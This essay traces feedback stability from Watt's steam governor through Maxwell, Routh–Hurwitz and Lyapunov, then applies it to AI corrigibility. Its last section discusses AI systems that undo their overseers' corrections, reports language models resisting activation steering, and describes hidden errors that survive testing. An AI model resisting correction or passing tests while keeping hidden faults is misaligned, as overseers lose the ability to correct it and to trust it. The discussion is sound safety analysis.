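# Stability in feedback control and the control of machines, from steam governors to advanced AI

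## Feedback loops and the steam-engine governor

A governor is a device that uses feedback to hold a machine's speed nearly constant. The most famous is the centrifugal governor that James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton designed for the steam engine in 1788. It measures the engine's speed and adjusts the steam supply in response, which changes the speed. This is a feedback loop, an arrangement in which a system's output affects its input. Engineers design such loops using a body of mathematics called control theory.

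People who worry about advanced AI have adopted this vocabulary because they expect AI systems to keep changing after release, so a good initial setting may not last. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, compares the problem to flying a spacecraft, which reaches its target by using sensors and steering to correct its course along the way. Others want guarantees. *Out of Control* (2025) and *Controllable AI* (2026) both argue that the mathematics engineers use to keep complex systems safe could also keep AI safe.

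### How the governor works

The first engine with Watt's governor was in Boulton's factory in Birmingham. The Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*, a catalogue entry, records that it drove 43 metal-polishing machines for 70 years. It was called the "Lap" engine because this kind of polishing was known as "lapping".

Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from an upright spindle, which the engine turns. The faster the spindle turns, the further out the balls swing. Linked rods carry their movement to a valve in the steam pipe.

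Now suppose ten of the polishing machines stop. The load on the engine falls while the steam still pushes as hard as before, so the surplus force speeds up the flywheel and the spindle. The balls fly outward and rise. The linkage partly closes the valve, less steam reaches the cylinder, and the speed drops back. When the ten machines start again, the engine slows, the balls sink, the valve opens, and the speed recovers.

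Engineers have names for the parts of this loop, and the same names apply to a thermostat or an autopilot. The engine, with its flywheel and load, is the controlled system. The balls are the sensor, since their height varies with the engine's speed. The steam valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the controlled system. The controller turns the sensor's measurement into an action. Here it is only the linkage between the balls and the valve, and its rods fix how far the valve moves for a given movement of the balls. The set point is the speed the controller is meant to hold, and the error is the gap between the set point and the actual speed. A disturbance is anything that pushes the speed away from the set point, such as a change in load or boiler pressure.

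Gain is how strongly the controller responds to a given error. A linkage that closes the valve by a tenth when the engine runs one revolution per minute too fast has twice the gain of one that closes it by a twentieth.

A real governor does not divide cleanly into these parts. Watt's balls both measure the speed and supply the force that moves the valve, and this combination later caused trouble. The length of the arms and the adjustment of the rods determine the set point, and no component holds it as a number and subtracts the speed from it.

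### Open and closed loops, negative and positive feedback

An open-loop controller acts without measuring the result. *Introduction to Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a kitchen toaster, which heats for a set time whatever the colour of the bread. A driver who watches the road and corrects the steering closes the loop.

Some devices look like closed loops but are not. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented a windmill whose sails pivoted against a counterweight. A strong wind overcame the counterweight and tilted the sails, which slowed the mill. The historian Otto Mayr (1970), in *The Origins of Feedback Control*, does not count this as feedback, because nothing in the mechanism sensed speed, the quantity Lee wanted to control. If the millstones had sped up for a reason other than the wind, such as the grain running out, the tilt of the sails would have stayed about the same.

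The same patent does contain a closed loop. Lee mounted a small wind-wheel, the fantail, at right angles to the main sails and geared it to the mill's movable cap. Whenever the wind came from the side, it spun the fantail, which turned the cap until the sails faced the wind again and the fantail stopped.

Feedback lets a controller correct an error without identifying its cause. Watt's governor makes the same correction for a drop in load as for a hotter fire, because both make the engine run faster. Karl Johan Åström adds in his lecture slides *History of Control* that feedback can make good systems out of bad components and stabilize a system that would otherwise be unstable. But even when everything works well, the governor can act only after the speed has departed from the desired value.

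Negative feedback reduces a deviation, and positive feedback enlarges it. If a fitter connected the linkage of Watt's governor backwards, so that rising balls opened the valve, its feedback would become positive. A slight excess of speed would then let in more steam and speed the engine up further, until the valve was wide open. A slight shortfall would cut the steam until the engine stopped. Negative feedback is therefore the useful kind for holding a speed steady, and "negative" here does not mean "bad".

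These terms did not exist in Watt's day. Mayr credits "feedback" to radio pioneers around the start of the twentieth century. Stuart Bennett, in *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (1996), dates it to the 1920s, when radio engineers used it to describe the unwanted leaking of an amplifier's output back into its input.

### Older regulators and the Albion Mill

Feedback is far older than the steam engine. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock that needed a steady trickle of water, which he maintained with a float that rose with the water level and throttled the inflow. Early in the seventeenth century, the Dutch engineer Cornelis Drebbel made a furnace that regulated its own heat. As the temperature rose, expanding air or alcohol pushed up a column of mercury, which raised a rod that closed a damper over the fire. According to Mayr, Drebbel wanted the steady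 heat for turning base metals into gold. C. C. Bissell points out in *A History of Automatic Control* that the regulator also had screws for changing the set point.

Watt's governor descended directly from a device used in flour mills. Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so eighteenth-century millwrights built devices called lift-tenters to press them back together. In 1787 Thomas Mead patented a version that sensed the speed with a whirling pendulum. He used a second set of pendulums to reduce the area of the sails when the mill ran too fast, which was true feedback control of speed.

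In May 1788 Boulton visited the Albion Mill in London, which he and Watt were building to show off Watt's new rotary engine. There he saw a lift-tenter controlled by a centrifugal pendulum, which he described in a letter to Watt on 28 May. Watt and his colleagues had designed a version for the steam engine by November, and the first governor was running on the "Lap" engine around the turn of the year. Watt did not patent it because he considered it a new use of an old pendulum. Instead, he and Boulton asked their first customers to keep it out of sight, but Bissell dates the first copy to 1793. By the late 1860s Britain had about 75,000 governors.

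### Moderators and true governors

Watt's governor could not hold an engine at the same speed when its load changed, however it was adjusted. The engineer C. W. Siemens explained why from the device's geometry in his 1866 paper *On Uniform Rotation*. With ten polishing machines idle, the engine needs less steam, so the valve must stay further closed than before. This requires the balls to stay further out, which requires the spindle to keep turning faster. The engine therefore settles at a somewhat higher speed until the load returns. Siemens thought "governor" was an inappropriate name and called the device a "moderator", because it limits changes of speed without cancelling them.

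Two years later the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, put the point into an equation. Let V be the normal speed and v the actual speed. P is the driving power, R the resistance of the load, M the machine's moment of inertia (its reluctance to change speed), and F the strength with which the regulator responds to each unit of excess speed. In slightly modernised notation, the machine obeys

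M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

Once the speed has stopped changing, the left side is zero, and what remains is

v = V + (P − R)/F

Suppose an engine should run at 50 revolutions per minute, but idle machines leave a surplus of 20 units of driving power. If the regulator removes 5 units for each revolution per minute above 50, the engine settles at 54. If the builder doubles the regulator's strength, so that F is 10, it settles at 52. More gain reduces the lasting error, but no finite gain eliminates it. Control engineers now call this proportional control, and the lasting error its offset.

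A governor, in the strict sense used by Siemens and Maxwell, keeps acting as long as the error lasts. A boy at the steam valve would do this if he kept slowly closing it while the engine ran too fast and slowly opening it while the engine ran too slow. He would stop only at the right speed, wherever the valve then stood, so the engine could run at the same speed under a light load and a heavy one with different valve positions. Watt's linkage instead ties each valve position to a different speed.

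The electrical engineer Fleeming Jenkin built a machine that did the boy's job. Weighted pieces spinning with the main shaft rubbed against the edge of a loose wheel. The friction grew with the speed and tended to turn the wheel, which tightened a brake on the shaft. A hanging weight pulled the wheel the other way and slackened the brake. The wheel could come to rest only where friction and weight balanced, which happened at a single speed. How tight the brake was at that speed depended on the load.

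Maxwell found a further property in the idealised version of such a governor. Let x be the total angle through which the machine has turned, y the total movement of the regulating wheel, and B the wheel's inertia. Then

B dy/dt = F(x − Vt)

When the wheel is at rest, the left side is zero, so x = Vt. The machine is back at its normal speed and has corrected for every turn it lost or gained during the disturbance. In Jenkin's actual machine, drag on the wheel prevented this correction, but the final speed was still right. This kind of control is now called integral action because the correction depends on the error added up over time.

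Siemens and his brother Werner had achieved the same result by a different method in the 1840s. Their "chronometric" governor compared the engine with a separate pendulum rotating at a constant rate. When the engine ran ahead of or behind the pendulum, gearing between the two moved the valve. The Astronomer Royal used the design to drive instruments at Greenwich almost as regularly as a chronometer, although Siemens admitted that it needed delicate adjustment and frequent attention.

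Everyday usage never adopted the distinction. Watt's moderator is still a governor to almost everyone who writes about it.

### Hunting

Because more gain shrinks the error, engineers built more sensitive governors, but the speed of many of their engines began to oscillate. Bennett finds reports of this from the early years of the nineteenth century. Even when the load was steady, or had changed only once, the engine ran alternately fast and slow, with the balls rising and falling and the valve opening and closing in time with them. This is called hunting. In the popular book *All About Engines*, Edward Cressy (1918) explained that a sensitive governor, once disturbed, seems to be "hunting" for variations in the engine "which do not really occur".

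Siemens described how Watt's governor begins to oscillate when part of the engine's load is removed. The flywheel speeds up, but the valve and its joints stick, and the extra centrifugal force on the balls is at first too small to free them. By the time the force is large enough, the engine is running well above the speed that would hold the valve in its proper new position, so the balls close the valve too far. The engine then slows too much, the governor corrects late in the other direction, and a series of fluctuations follows before the valve settles.

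Maxwell reported an observation that seems to count against this account, which blames the governor's weakness and implies that a more forceful one should help. Jenkin's governor had adjustments that altered its regulating power. As these made the regulation quicker, the governor eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Beyond that point, the swings grew until the governor reached the limits of its travel.

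The two reports are compatible because the force a governor can exert on the valve differs from its gain. A governor can be too weak to start the valve moving promptly and still push it much too far once it moves.

Friction can also either encourage hunting or calm it. Sticking in the valve delays the correction and helps to start the hunting, while drag that grows with the speed of the moving parts, as in a thick liquid, calms it. Maxwell advised hanging the weight of Jenkin's governor in such a liquid, and the governors in Cressy's book used a dash-pot, a small piston working in a cylinder, for the same purpose. Marine engineers of the period also knew that a governor could hold an engine's speed too closely. One that held it within 1 per cent was a bad choice where the load might vanish suddenly and the flywheel was light, because it was liable to hunt.

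A governor can hunt even when no part is broken and no linkage is connected backwards. If the engine is held at a steady speed above the set point, the governor closes the valve, as it should. But when the same governor is left to run with the same engine, it can shake the engine harder than any change of load would, and this may start just when an engineer has adjusted the governor to regulate better. Several mathematicians wrote equations for the motion of governors before Maxwell. His explanation of the shaking depended on working out whether a small disturbance dies away.

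## Stability as the dying away of disturbances

Astronomers ran into unstable governors decades before Maxwell wrote about them. A star soon drifts out of a telescope's view unless something turns the telescope against the Earth's rotation at a steady rate. In the 1830s George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, designed a clockwork drive to do this for a 20-foot telescope at Cambridge. His *Account of the Northumberland Equatoreal and Dome, Attached to the Cambridge Observatory* (1844) explains how it worked. A 688-pound weight drove the clockwork. When the drive ran fast, two whirling balls spread apart and raised a lever against the underside of a spinning wheel, and the friction held the balls to about one turn a second.

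The drive ran very evenly, but Challis, a Cambridge professor, found that its rate changed slightly when the telescope was out of balance. This was the lasting error of a moderator. Airy suspected that the friction came on too gradually, and he suggested increasing the gain by rearranging the levers so that the same spread of the balls would raise the lever further. Yet as Bissell notes, Airy had shown in his own 1840 mathematical analysis of such drives that feedback could make them unstable. He could not solve his equation for the regulator, so he had no general way to calculate how much gain was too much.

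### Maxwell's four kinds of disturbance

In the 1860s Maxwell and Jenkin were helping to fix the value of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, by spinning a coil of wire. They needed steady rotation. The result depended on the coil's speed, which Jenkin's governor controlled, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's catalogue entry *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*.

Maxwell had already used stability to settle a question in astronomy. Bittanti (2015), in *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science*, describes the essay on Saturn's rings that won Maxwell the Adams Prize, a Cambridge mathematics award, in 1857. The rings had lasted for ages, so Maxwell rejected any model in which a small displacement would grow. He ruled out a uniform solid ring because the slightest shift off centre would end with it falling onto the planet. A ring of separate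 satellites could last if Saturn was heavy enough. For 100 equal satellites, by Maxwell's formula, Saturn had to weigh more than 4,352 times as much as the ring.

In *On Governors* he put the same question to a machine. He treated its motion as a steady rotation plus a disturbance, and the disturbance as a sum of simpler motions. Each of these can do one of four things:

- grow steadily
- die away steadily
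- swing back and forth, with each swing larger than the last
- swing back and forth, with each swing smaller than the last

In a good governor, every component of a disturbance dies away, with or without oscillation. Mathematicians now call this asymptotic stability. A weaker sense of stability requires only that small disturbances stay small. A single growing component makes the governor unstable, however small it starts, because it eventually outgrows all the others.

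### What a root means

Maxwell reduced the question to the signs of a few numbers. The moderator from his paper shows how. Let u be the amount by which the engine's speed exceeds the speed at which it will settle. With M for the machine's inertia and F for the regulator's strength, as before, the excess obeys

M du/dt = −Fu

So u always changes at a rate proportional to itself, which makes it an exponential function of time, u = u₀eⁿᵗ. Here u₀ is the excess at the start, t is time, e is about 2.718 and n is −F/M. If F/M is 0.5 per second, 37 per cent of the excess remains after two seconds and 14 per cent after four. The disturbance dies away if n is negative and grows if n is positive.

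A machine with more moving parts has a longer equation, but the method is the same. Substituting eⁿᵗ for the disturbance turns the differential equation into a polynomial equation for n, called the characteristic equation. Each solution, or root, contributes one component to the motion.

Some roots may be complex numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Maxwell, following the usage of his time, called them "impossible" roots, although the motion they describe is real enough. They come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and together a pair produces an oscillation:

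eᵃᵗ cos(bt + β)

The number b sets how fast the machine swings, and β sets where in the swing it begins. The swings grow if a, the real part of the root, is positive, shrink if it is negative, and stay the same size if it is zero. Maxwell's condition for a good governor is therefore that every root has a negative real part.

Engines with Watt's governor did hunt, but Maxwell's equation for the moderator does not predict it. The equation has one root, −F/M, which is negative however large F is, so more gain only makes the engine settle faster. Hunting is missing because the equation assumes that the regulator responds instantly to the speed, as if the balls and the valve had no inertia.

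### Jenkin's governor

For Jenkin's governor Maxwell did include the inertia of the regulating part, the loose wheel that works the brake. Let y be the wheel's angle, counted from the position where it will finally rest, and u again the excess speed of the shaft. For small disturbances, Maxwell's two equations reduce to

B d²y/dt² = Fu − Y dy/dt

M du/dt = −Fu − Gy

B is the inertia of the wheel and M is that of the rest of the machine. F is the friction per unit of excess speed. It appears in both equations because the same friction turns the wheel and slows the shaft. Y is the drag on the moving wheel from its lubricant and from the thick liquid in which its weight hangs. G is the strength of the brake, measured as the resistance it adds per unit of angle the wheel turns.

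Now suppose that u = Ueⁿᵗ and y = Aeⁿᵗ, where U and A are fixed numbers. Each differentiation multiplies by n, and the exponentials cancel:

n(Bn + Y)A = FU

(Mn + F)U = −GA

Eliminating U and A leaves n(Bn + Y)(Mn + F) = −FG, and multiplying out the brackets gives Maxwell's cubic:

MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0

Maxwell stated without proof when all three roots have negative real parts, but a short argument is enough. Divide the cubic by MB and write it as n³ + a₁n² + a₂n + a₃ = 0, with all three coefficients positive. Every cubic has at least one real root. Here it must be negative, since zero or a positive n would make the left side positive. Call this root −r. Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, a set of lecture slides, takes the next step, which is to split the cubic into factors:

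(n + r)(n² + bn + c)

Comparing coefficients gives a₁ = r + b, a₂ = rb + c and a₃ = rc. Since r and a₃ are positive, c is positive too, and the two remaining roots have negative real parts exactly when b is positive. A little algebra shows that

a₁a₂ − a₃ = b(r² + a₂)

The bracket on the right is positive, so b is positive exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than a₃. For Jenkin's governor this becomes

G < Y(F/M + Y/B)

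The brake may be only so strong, and the limit depends on the drag and on the inertia of the parts.

When M = B = F = Y = 1, the cubic is n³ + 2n² + n + G = 0 and the limit on G is 2. The table shows the effect of strengthening the brake.

| Brake strength G | Roots | Motion after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13, −0.59, −1.28 | dies away without oscillating |
| 1 | −1.75, −0.12 ± 0.74i | each swing is 36% as large as the one before |
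| 2 | −2, ±i | the swings neither shrink nor grow |
| 3 | −2.17, 0.09 ± 1.17i | each swing is 60% larger than the one before |

At G = 3, the equations predict swings a hundred times their original size after ten cycles. A real governor, like Jenkin's, would reach the end of its travel before then. The wheel's inertia keeps it turning after the shaft has returned to its proper speed, so the brake stays too tight and the shaft slows too far. With a stronger brake, the same overshoot of the wheel causes a larger speed error in the other direction.

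The real root moves the opposite way, from −1.75 to −2 to −2.17 as G rises from 1 to 3, so this component of the disturbance dies away faster while the machine becomes unstable. Maxwell thought inventors missed the danger for this reason. He wrote that inventors "naturally confine their attention" to the motion they designed the machine to make, which the real root generally describes. The complex roots describe the dangerous motion, which inventors did not generally notice.

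His remedy was to add drag. If the engineer keeps G at 3 but thickens the liquid until Y is 2, the limit on G rises from 2 to 6, and each swing is again less than half the size of the one before. Too much drag, however, slows recovery. With G at 1 and Y at 20, the governor is stable but takes more than twice as long to recover as it does with Y at 1, because the wheel can hardly move. Maxwell also suggested fixing a vessel of thick liquid to the main shaft. At a steady speed the liquid turns with the vessel and has no effect, but it resists any change of speed.

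Without drag, Y and the limit on G are both zero, so any brake makes the governor unstable. Maxwell's idealised governor, which made up every lost turn, had no drag on its wheel and so could never have settled. Jenkin's machine had drag, which kept it stable but prevented it from making up every lost turn.

### The general test

Maxwell's condition worked for cubics, but machines could easily have more complicated equations. He considered one himself, a governor that combined Jenkin's design with one by the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Its characteristic equation was of the fifth degree:

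n⁵ + pn⁴ + qn³ + rn² + sn + t = 0

Engineers had already built and used the governor when Maxwell found that stability required pq > r and ps > t. He could not show that these two conditions were enough, and hoped that mathematicians would take up the problem.

In Russia, Ivan Vyshnegradskii, an engineering professor in St Petersburg who later became finance minister, studied the steam engine with Watt's kind of governor. He published a summary in 1876. Unlike Maxwell's moderator equation, his model gave the balls a mass, and it led to a cubic. He then rescaled the unit of time so that any such cubic took the form

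z³ + hz² + kz + 1 = 0

Only two numbers, h and k, remained, so he could represent every machine of this type as a point on a flat diagram. The curve hk = 1 separates the stable machines from the unstable ones, and other boundaries show whether a disturbance dies away with or without oscillation. An engineer could plot a proposed design and see which changes would make it stable. In the example of Jenkin's governor, hk equals 2/G, so as the strength of the brake, G, increases from 1 to 3, the point crosses the curve at G = 2.

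Åström lists the practical rules that Vyshnegradskii drew from his model. The engine becomes less stable with heavier governor balls, less friction in the governor, a lighter flywheel, or a smaller difference between its settled speeds under light and heavy loads. Engineers had been trying to remove this difference, called the offset, which is why their more accurate governors tended to hunt.

These rules do not always hold for other machines. A heavier flywheel makes Vyshnegradskii's engine more stable but Jenkin's governor less stable. In the example, doubling M from 1 to 2 lowers the limit on G from 2 to 1.5.

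Meanwhile, Cambridge had set "The criterion of dynamical stability" as the subject of the Adams Prize for 1875, and Maxwell was one of the examiners. Edward Routh, who had finished first in the university's 1854 mathematics examination, ahead of Maxwell in second, won the prize in 1877 with an essay that solved the problem for equations of any degree.

No general formula in ordinary arithmetic and roots exists for solving equations of the fifth degree and above. But as Bittanti points out, stability depends only on the signs of the real parts, and finding those is much easier than finding the roots. Routh's method needs nothing but multiplication, subtraction and division of the coefficients. Take this equation, invented for the purpose:

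n⁵ + n⁴ + 3n³ + 2n² + 4n + 1 = 0

It satisfies both of Maxwell's conditions, since 1 × 3 is greater than 2 and 1 × 4 is greater than 1. Routh's test starts with the coefficients placed alternately in two rows, with 1, 3, 4 above and 1, 2, 1 below. Each further row is calculated from the two rows above it. If the upper of those rows is a₁, a₂, a₃ and the lower is b₁, b₂, b₃, the first number in the new row is (b₁a₂ − a₁b₂)/b₁ and the second is (b₁a₃ − a₁b₃)/b₁, with any missing entry counted as zero.

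The third row therefore begins with (1 × 3 − 1 × 2)/1 = 1 and continues with (1 × 4 − 1 × 1)/1 = 3. The fourth begins with (1 × 2 − 1 × 3)/1 = −1. The complete table is:

| Row | First number | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | |
| 5 | 4 | | |
| 6 | 1 | | |

The machine is stable only if every number in the first column is positive, and here one is negative. The sign changes twice down the column, from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 4, which means that two roots have positive real parts. Solving the equation on a computer confirms this and gives the pair as about 0.36 ± 1.31i, so the machine would oscillate more and more violently. Maxwell's two conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

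The same problem came up again in Zurich in 1893, when Aurel Stodola, an engineer at the Polytechnic, was studying the control of a high-pressure water turbine. He first described it with a cubic equation and used Vyshnegradskii's method. A more realistic description needed an equation of the seventh degree, so he asked a mathematician colleague, Adolf Hurwitz, for a general test of stability. Stodola published Hurwitz's answer in an engineering journal in 1894, and Hurwitz published it with a proof in 1895.

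Hurwitz arranged the coefficients in a square grid and required a series of determinants (numbers calculated from parts of the grid) to be positive. For a cubic, this test reduces to Maxwell's condition. In 1911 the Italian mathematician Enrico Bompiani showed that Routh's and Hurwitz's tests are equivalent, and engineers now call them the Routh–Hurwitz criterion. Neither Routh nor Hurwitz had known that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the underlying problem in the 1850s.

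Cambridge seems to have taught the stability of governors from about Routh's time, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. But for many years ordinary engineers knew nothing of the theory. Åström attributes this partly to Maxwell's examples, which were governors for scientific instruments rather than typical engines. Stodola wrote for engineers about a machine they used, and the later editions of a leading German textbook on engine control, by Max Tolle, included Hurwitz's test.

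Stodola was also able to raise the gain considerably by fitting his turbine with an inertia governor, which responds to both the speed and how quickly it is changing. Such a governor can begin to correct a sudden change before the error becomes large.

### What the test requires

Routh's and Hurwitz's tests require an equation for the machine. Maxwell explained how to measure the numbers in his equation. To find F, an experimenter disconnects the brake, fixes the loose wheel in place and runs the machine at two driving powers. Dividing the difference in power by the difference in speed gives F. To find G, the experimenter lets the governor work normally and compares the wheel's position at the two powers.

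These numbers must also stay the same. The normal speed of a machine with Jenkin's governor depended on the friction of the governor's rubbing surfaces, and Maxwell warned that nobody could keep those surfaces always in the same condition. A calculation made with last month's friction might therefore not describe the machine today.

Leaving a moving part out of the equation can be worse than getting a number wrong. The moderator's equation is stable at any gain because it leaves out the inertia of the balls. Stodola had similar reasons to distrust his cubic, and used a seventh-degree equation to describe the turbine more accurately. The test can establish with certainty whether the equation is stable, but whether the result holds for the machine depends on what the engineer included in the equation.

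The equation must also be linear, meaning that each force is a fixed multiple of a disturbance or of its rate of change. Few real forces are exactly linear. The friction in Jenkin's governor rose with the square of the speed, and Maxwell replaced the curve with a straight line because the speed varied only within narrow limits. A line that touches the curve at 50 revolutions per minute works well near that speed. At 51 revolutions the square is 2,601 and the line gives 2,600, but at 70 the square is 4,900 and the line gives only 4,500.

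Some forces, such as the friction in the valve that Siemens described, have no useful straight-line approximation even for small movements. Maxwell's "viscosity" covers only resistance roughly proportional to speed, so his theory explains the dancing of Jenkin's governor better than it explains hunting caused by a sticking valve.

For the same reason, we cannot tell from the roots how large a disturbance a machine can recover from, since they are the same for a light tap on the shaft and for the sudden loss of the whole load. A governor with G = 1 will recover from the tap, but the loss of the load may drive its wheel to the end of its travel, where the brake cannot tighten any further and Maxwell's equations no longer describe the machine.

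## Stability as a return to a safe region

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation contains a method that can often show how large a disturbance a machine can survive. Like Maxwell with Saturn's rings, Lyapunov came to stability through a problem with uses in astronomy. His master's thesis was about the shapes a rotating mass of fluid can keep.

### Staying near and coming back

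An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in if nothing disturbs it, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. In Lyapunov's definition, an equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every motion that begins within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever.

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every motion that starts close enough to it also approaches it over time. Friction makes a hanging pendulum asymptotically stable, because the pendulum gradually comes to rest after a small push. Without friction, it would keep swinging slightly forever, so it would be stable only in the weaker sense.

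The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. Asymptotic stability guarantees a basin, but the basin may be tiny or include every possible state.

### A quantity that can only fall

There is no handy formula for the angle of a swinging pendulum with friction at each moment. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, shows that its energy is enough to settle the question. If b is the strength of the friction and ω the speed of the swing, the energy E obeys

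dE/dt = −bω²

The energy never rises, and it stops falling for good only when the pendulum has come to rest.

Lyapunov's second method replaces energy with any suitable quantity V, now called a Lyapunov function. V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby. If V never rises as the system moves, the equilibrium is stable. If V falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. A ball that can only roll downhill cannot climb out of a bowl, and V plays the same role as the ball's height.

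Tedrake works through a system with a single variable:

dx/dt = −x + x³

It has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. Take V = x²/2. The chain rule gives its rate of change directly from the equation of motion:

dV/dt = x(−x + x³) = −x²(1 − x²)

This is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, so we can tell without solving the equation that every starting point in that range returns to 0. V rises when x is above 1 or below −1.

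This equation has an exact solution, which confirms the result. A start at 0.9 falls to 0.60 after one unit of time, 0.27 after two and 0.10 after three. A start at 1.1 grows slowly at first, then reaches infinity before one unit of time has passed. Maxwell's method would not have revealed this growth, because it considers only behavior close to zero, where x³ is negligible. There the equation becomes dx/dt = −x, and its one root is −1.

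The basin also depends on numbers the engineer may not know exactly. The table shows what happens to a system that starts at 0.9 under some altered versions of the equation. Tedrake's notes cover the first two changes. In the last row, the constant push is a little stronger.

| dx/dt | Stable equilibrium | Basin | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x + x³ | 0 | −1 to 1 | returns |
| −x + 1.5x³ | 0 | −0.82 to 0.82 | runs away |
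| −x + x³ + 0.25 | 0.27 | −1.11 to 0.84 | runs away |
| −x + x³ + 0.4 | none | none | runs away |

Finding V is the hard part, since there is no general method for it. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys converse results, which establish the kinds of stability that guarantee a Lyapunov function exists. An engineer who fails to find one may therefore have overlooked it even though the system is stable.

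### From Kharkov to the US Air Force

According to *Stability, as told by its developers*, Lyapunov defended the dissertation at Kharkov and revised the 1907 French translation himself. Western engineers ignored his work for decades. In a 1964 talk, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, the American mathematician LaSalle said the method had "lain dormant for half a century" until Soviet researchers rediscovered it around the end of the Second World War. They then had it almost to themselves for more than ten years.

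Sputnik helped end the monopoly. Åström credits it with the 1957 decision to start translating the main Soviet control journal into English from cover to cover. Two years later the Princeton mathematician Solomon Lefschetz was still telling the US Air Force that researchers outside the Soviet Union had almost completely ignored these techniques. In 1960 Kalman and Bertram published an exposition for engineers, with applications to controller design, and LaSalle and Lefschetz followed with a book in 1961.

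By then the method had become a way of designing controllers as well as checking them. LaSalle explained that the designer picks V as a measure of the control error, then chooses a control action that makes V fall. To do this, the designer must be able to work out the error.

### The corrigibility basin

In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts and helps with correction by the people responsible for it. If Christiano is right, developers do not have to get a system's values exactly right at the first attempt. They have to get close enough for the remaining errors to shrink. The argument has three steps:

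1. A roughly corrigible system wants its overseers to find and fix its errors, and wants any successor it helps to build to serve their preferences.
2. With its help, their corrections bring it closer to full corrigibility.
3. Systems that start near the target therefore drift towards it.

The moving system here is the AI together with its developers, and each round of retraining is a step along its path. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, a comparison that Gillen (2025) quotes and then disputes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. An AI that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would want the mistake corrected.

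An older view in AI safety holds that a capable system will keep whatever goals it has, because it would achieve less of what it now wants if someone changed them. That would make bad goals stable too, in one of two senses. If the system leaves its own goals alone, they are like a ball on a flat table, which stays near where it was after a small push but doesn't roll back. If it also undoes other people's changes, every goal has its own basin, and a system with a bad goal returns to it after each attempt at correction. Christiano answers that a corrigible system cares about its overseer's preferences, which include being able to change the system.

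Language models already do something like undoing other people's changes, on a small scale. Researchers can steer a model by altering its internal activity while it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes detect this and restart their answer. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to monitor itself raised its rate of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. This resistance could protect a model against an attacker, but it could also interfere with people steering it for safety.

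One result in the same study bears on whether a willingness to be corrected reduces the error. When the researchers trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, it made more fresh attempts, but those attempts succeeded no more often than before. A model can learn to attempt corrections more often without getting better at them, though this is limited evidence because it comes from a single training recipe.

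### Is there a target, and who measures the distance?

Lyapunov's definitions presuppose an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. For full corrigibility to be an equilibrium, a fully corrigible system would have to stay fully corrigible. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility depends on first working out what humans value, and that this dependence grows as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. If overseers cannot say what would count as manipulating them, it is unclear which state the system should converge to.

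I think a defender of the basin can give some ground here without losing much.

It may be enough for the system to stay inside a region where people can still correct it, wherever in that region it settles. Control theory can guarantee this kind of confinement for some systems. In the equation dx/dt = −x + x³ + α, the equilibrium moves as α changes, but Tedrake shows that for any α between −0.25 and 0.25, an x that starts within 0.81 of zero stays within about 0.82 of it. Such a guarantee requires knowing how large α can get.

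A basin also has to return the system to safety after an error in any direction. Maxwell's rule was that a governor is unstable if even one component of its motion keeps growing. The same rule applies to AI systems, which can go wrong in a great many ways. Christiano granted that some small errors would throw a system off course, but hoped that developers could make them unlikely.

Gillen's main objection is that testing a system and fixing its faults works only until developers run out of faults that their tests can detect. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon stop the leaks, but most of the difficulty lies in working out how the ocean will differ from the lake. Machine learning makes this worse because developers can train away a bad behaviour without knowing whether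 they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

A small model makes the objection exact. Let x be the error that the tests detect and y the error that they miss, and suppose that retraining shrinks only x:

dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = 0

With V = (x² + y²)/2, dV/dt is −x². V never rises, so the target is stable in the weaker sense. But once x has decayed, V stops falling, and the hidden error y is still as large as it was at the start. If y instead grows by itself, say with dy/dt = 0.1y, the target is unstable even though the tests show x steadily improving.

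### A basin that moves

Gillen expects hidden errors to matter once conditions change. Developers test a system while it has little power and has not thought much about itself. Later it may have helped to run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. A habit of deferring to people might not survive these changes. For example, a system might defer only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does, which will eventually stop being true.

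In terms of the table, growing capability could narrow the basin, shift it or abolish it, and a system that was safely inside could find itself outside without having moved. LaSalle gave an example of a subtler failure, a spring whose damping keeps increasing:

d²x/dt² + (2 + eᵗ) dx/dt + x = 0

With constant damping, the spring would always come to rest at 0. Here x = 1 + e⁻ᵗ is a solution, so a spring that starts at 2 comes to rest at 1. Its energy keeps falling but never reaches zero, because the damping grows too quickly for the spring to return to 0. An AI system that became steadily harder to change might also stop short of the target, even if every correction had helped for years.

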